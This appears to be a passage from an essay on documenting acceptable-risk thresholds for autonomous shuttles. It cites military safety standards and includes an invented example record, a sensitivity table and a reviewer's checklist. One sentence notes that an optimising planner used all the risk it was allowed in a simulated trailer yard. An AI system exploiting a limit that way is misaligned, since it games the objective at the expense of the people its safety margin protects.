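*MIL-STD-882E* defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". On this definition, a risk becomes acceptable because that authority accepts it, so it matters a great deal who the authority is.

The standard grades each hazard by its severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone counts as a high risk if an accident is at least "occasional", serious if it is "remote" and medium if it is "improbable". Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a service's top acquisition executive decides whether to accept high risks, a program executive officer decides on serious ones, and the project manager decides on medium and low ones. The lead engineer must document the acceptance before anyone is exposed. A user representative of similar rank to the person deciding must formally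 agree to any serious or high risk.

The choice of exposure unit can change who has the authority to accept a risk. *MIL-STD-882E* generally treats a probability below one in a million as improbable. At 1e-7 deaths per hour, the shuttle risk would be medium, and the project's manager could accept it alone. But each shuttle drives 30,000 hours over its ten-year lifetime, which gives it a 0.003 chance of killing a pedestrian. The same risk is at least serious when counted per shuttle lifetime, and accepting it requires a more senior official and the users' agreement.

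Under rules for an Air Force test centre (Department of the Air Force, 2026), a hazard probability is meaningless without an exposure period. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) gives the example of a 1e-5 chance per flight hour of losing an aircraft. At that rate, a test programme of 100 hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one aircraft annually. The Air Force therefore requires an estimate of expected losses alongside the rate. The shuttle record should likewise give deaths per year.

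According to the standard, software needs different treatment because engineers can't estimate the failure probability of a software function from historical data. The amount of analysis and testing depends instead on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The shuttles' driving software would be in the most demanding class, which requires analysis of the code as well as thorough testing. If that work is incomplete, the project must treat the software's contribution as a high risk. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about which pedestrians the network will miss, so under these rules the decision might well go to the most senior official.

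This system would still leave out most of the people the shuttles endanger, because the user representative speaks for the organisation that operates the equipment or whose personnel are exposed, and pedestrians don't belong to such an organisation. The council is the closest equivalent to a user representative for the shuttles.

### A complete record for the shuttle service

All the entries below are invented, like the service itself.

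| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | A shuttle hits a pedestrian, who dies within 30 days. Injuries, passenger deaths and crashes that kill several people have separate limits. |
| Exposure unit | One operating hour. The fleet of 100 drives 300,000 hours a year. |
| Value | 1e-7, or 0.03 deaths a year. This limits the average over the rates that the assessors consider possible. |
| Principle used | Cost against harm: 75,000/(300,000 × 2.5 million). In addition, no resident may face a risk above 1e-4 a year. The highest calculated risk is 6e-5. |
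| Baseline data and their date | Three pedestrian deaths in 3 million bus hours, 1986–2025. The 95% confidence interval is 2e-7 to 3e-6 per hour. |
| Alternatives rejected | 1e-6, the buses' hourly rate: four times as many deaths a year as the buses caused. 2.5e-7, the buses' yearly deaths: no improvement for pedestrians. 1.7e-8, the MEM limit for the most exposed resident: slowing the shuttles at that stop costs less. |
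| Who decided, and for whom | The town council, for all residents, after a hearing for people along the routes. The operator supplied the costs and hours. |
| When, relative to the test results | 14 January 2026. The first tests began on 2 March 2026. |
| Division into budgets | Detector misses: 5e-8. Planning violations: 5e-8. Each equals 5e-6 per encounter if one in 1,000 is fatal. |
| What would reopen it | A pedestrian death, higher speeds, new routes, a new detector, a fleet more than 10% larger, or a cheaper safety measure. Otherwise, a yearly review. |

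The budget entry shows a mistake in the operator's plan. The plan allots the whole target to detector misses and planning violations, leaving nothing for brake failures or hazards nobody has thought of. If the operator reserved a fifth of the target for these, the limit for each component would fall from 5e-6 to 4e-6 per encounter. If it assumed that missed risks are three times as large as known ones, as in NASA's early flights, the limit would fall to 1.25e-6.

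The last entry matters because an acceptance doesn't cover a changed system. Under American defence policy, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment, according to a policy briefing published by the NDIA. DE&S adds that new technology can make a previously rejected safety measure practicable. The Air Force test centre reviews its high risks every year, medium ones every two years and low ones every three, as well as after any modification. A yearly review seems right for the shuttles, since their software changes often.

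A record should also show how much depends on the chosen threshold. The next table compares the target with thresholds ten times looser and ten times stricter. The planner's margin assumes the heavy-tailed prediction errors used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

| Consequence | α = 1e-6 | α = 1e-7 | α = 1e-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Yearly risk to the most exposed resident | 6e-4 | 6e-5 | 6e-6 |
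| Misses and violations allowed a year | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Limit per encounter for each component | 5e-5 | 5e-6 | 5e-7 |
| Planner's margin around a pedestrian | 3.2 m | 7.0 m | 15 m |
| Hours without a death for 95% confidence | 3 million (10 years) | 30 million (100 years) | 300 million (1,000 years) |
| Hours without a miss or violation for 95% confidence | 3,000 (4 days) | 30,000 (5 weeks) | 300,000 (1 year) |
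| Yearly spending on safety, compared with the target | 173,000 less | – | 173,000 more |

Each year, the looser threshold would save the operator 173,000 and cause 0.27 more deaths. The saving is about 640,000 per additional death, a quarter of the value the council placed on preventing one. The looser threshold would also expose one resident to six times the permitted individual risk, and direct proof would still take ten years.

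The stricter threshold would cost 6.4 million for each death prevented, more than twice the council's value. But a council that valued preventing a death at 7 million, well within the published range of 1 to 15 million, would prefer 1e-8 to 1e-7. The table therefore supports the operator's target only if one accepts the council's figure. The operator would also need to change the design, because a shuttle can't stay 15 metres from pedestrians on an ordinary street. It would have to slow down much more or use separate lanes.

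### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can check for seven common faults without repeating the whole analysis.

| Fault | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure unit | Nobody can convert the number into harm per year | Ask what the number is counted per, then multiply by the yearly exposure |
| A round default, such as 0.05 or 0.1 | The only reason given is that the value is "typical" | Ask what would change at half or twice the value |
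| One value for every severity | The same limit covers a bruise and a death | Ask for a limit on each kind of harm |
| A citation chain that ends in a copy | The last source gives the number as an example or a convention | Follow the citations until they reach a calculation or a decision |
| A value changed after the results | The current version is dated after the first tests | Compare all dated versions and ask for the reason for each change |
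| A value equal to what the data could just prove | α is close to 3 divided by the failure-free test hours | Ask for a reason that would hold with half the data |
| Component levels that don't add up | The total exceeds the target or leaves no room for other hazards | Convert every level to the same unit and add them |

These signs are reasons to ask further questions, but they don't prove that the value is wrong. The shuttle target of 1e-7 is a round number, but the record includes a calculation that leads to it. For the planner, 0.05 might also be right if violations were mild enough, though the operator would have to show how rarely they were fatal.

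The severity test also applies within categories. *MIL-STD-882E* puts any accident that could cause a death in its top category, whether it could kill one person or a hundred, and it puts financial losses of $10 million or more there too. A project could therefore use the categories correctly and still have a single limit for very different accidents.

Component limits can be added only if they are in the same unit. Twelve components, each with a limit of 1e-8 deaths per hour, add up to 1.2e-7 deaths per hour, which is over the shuttle target. A detector limit per encounter and a planner limit per time step can't be added until someone has converted both to deaths per hour.

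A record can pass all seven tests and still contain a bad judgement, such as too low a value for a death. DE&S recommends repeating the analysis for selected parts of a safety argument to see whether it leads to the same conclusion. The reviewer could give another analyst the principle, the costs and the baseline data but withhold the chosen α. If the analyst arrived at a different value, such as 1e-8, the operator would have to explain the difference. Withholding α also guards against confirmation bias, which Hawkins says is more likely when a team writes its safety case after finishing the system.

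### Objections to writing the number down

A victim's family might use the record in court, and the jury experiments make this a reasonable fear for a company's lawyers. But makers of vehicles and medical devices have to document their acceptance criteria for regulators anyway, so their only choice is whether to include a convincing reason. The shuttle record also shows that the council, not the operator, set the value of a death.

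This reply is weaker for a company that no regulator supervises, because it might lose more money in court by keeping an honest record. The argument for keeping one anyway is that the people exposed to the risk can't judge or contest a limit they have never seen, and their claim to do both seems stronger than the company's interest in avoiding damages.

Another objection is that a single number makes the boundary between safe and unsafe look sharper than it is. DNV considers it usually impractical to split risks into acceptable and unacceptable, because they are complex and uncertain. An operator whose estimate is 0.9e-7 shouldn't feel much safer than one whose estimate is 1.1e-7. This is a good reason to report a range for the estimated risk and include a sensitivity table, but it isn't a reason to replace numbers with words. DE&S notes that terms such as "improbable" and "high" are open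 to interpretation even when a team has defined them clearly. The Air Force test centre labels most risks that are "serious" under *MIL-STD-882E* as "medium", but labels serious software risks as "high". Someone who read only "medium" in a record could easily underestimate the risk.

Critics could also say that a limit encourages engineers to stop making a system safer once it meets the limit. The worry is more serious for software, because an optimiser can use all the risk it is allowed, as the improved planner by Huang and colleagues did in the simulated trailer yard.

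The usual remedy, as in HSE's tolerability bands, is to keep a duty to reduce risk even when it is already below the limit. Britain's Ministry of Defence applies a similar test in its *Risk Acceptance* procedure (2022). Managers should accept a risk only if it is tolerable and the project has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and a tight project budget does not excuse a failure to do so. The operator could include this duty in its record and penalize the planner for every violation, to discourage even those the limit would allow.

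There is little evidence on whether written criteria change what companies do. A review of DE&S after a fatal accident found signs that some project teams were not reviewing their safety arguments, although their management system required it. Hawkins quotes an inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which dismissed the aircraft's safety case as a "paperwork" exercise that missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. These cases suggest that a record helps only if someone uses it to question the design.

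Publishing the criteria makes it easier for outsiders to question them, as Lewis did when testing HSE's limit and Eijgenraam did when correcting the flood formula. Such challenges can improve the reasoning behind a threshold, but neither example shows that publishing reduces deaths, because neither compares accidents before and after publication. The argument for publishing a threshold therefore depends mainly on the right of people exposed to the risk to know the threshold and contest it.
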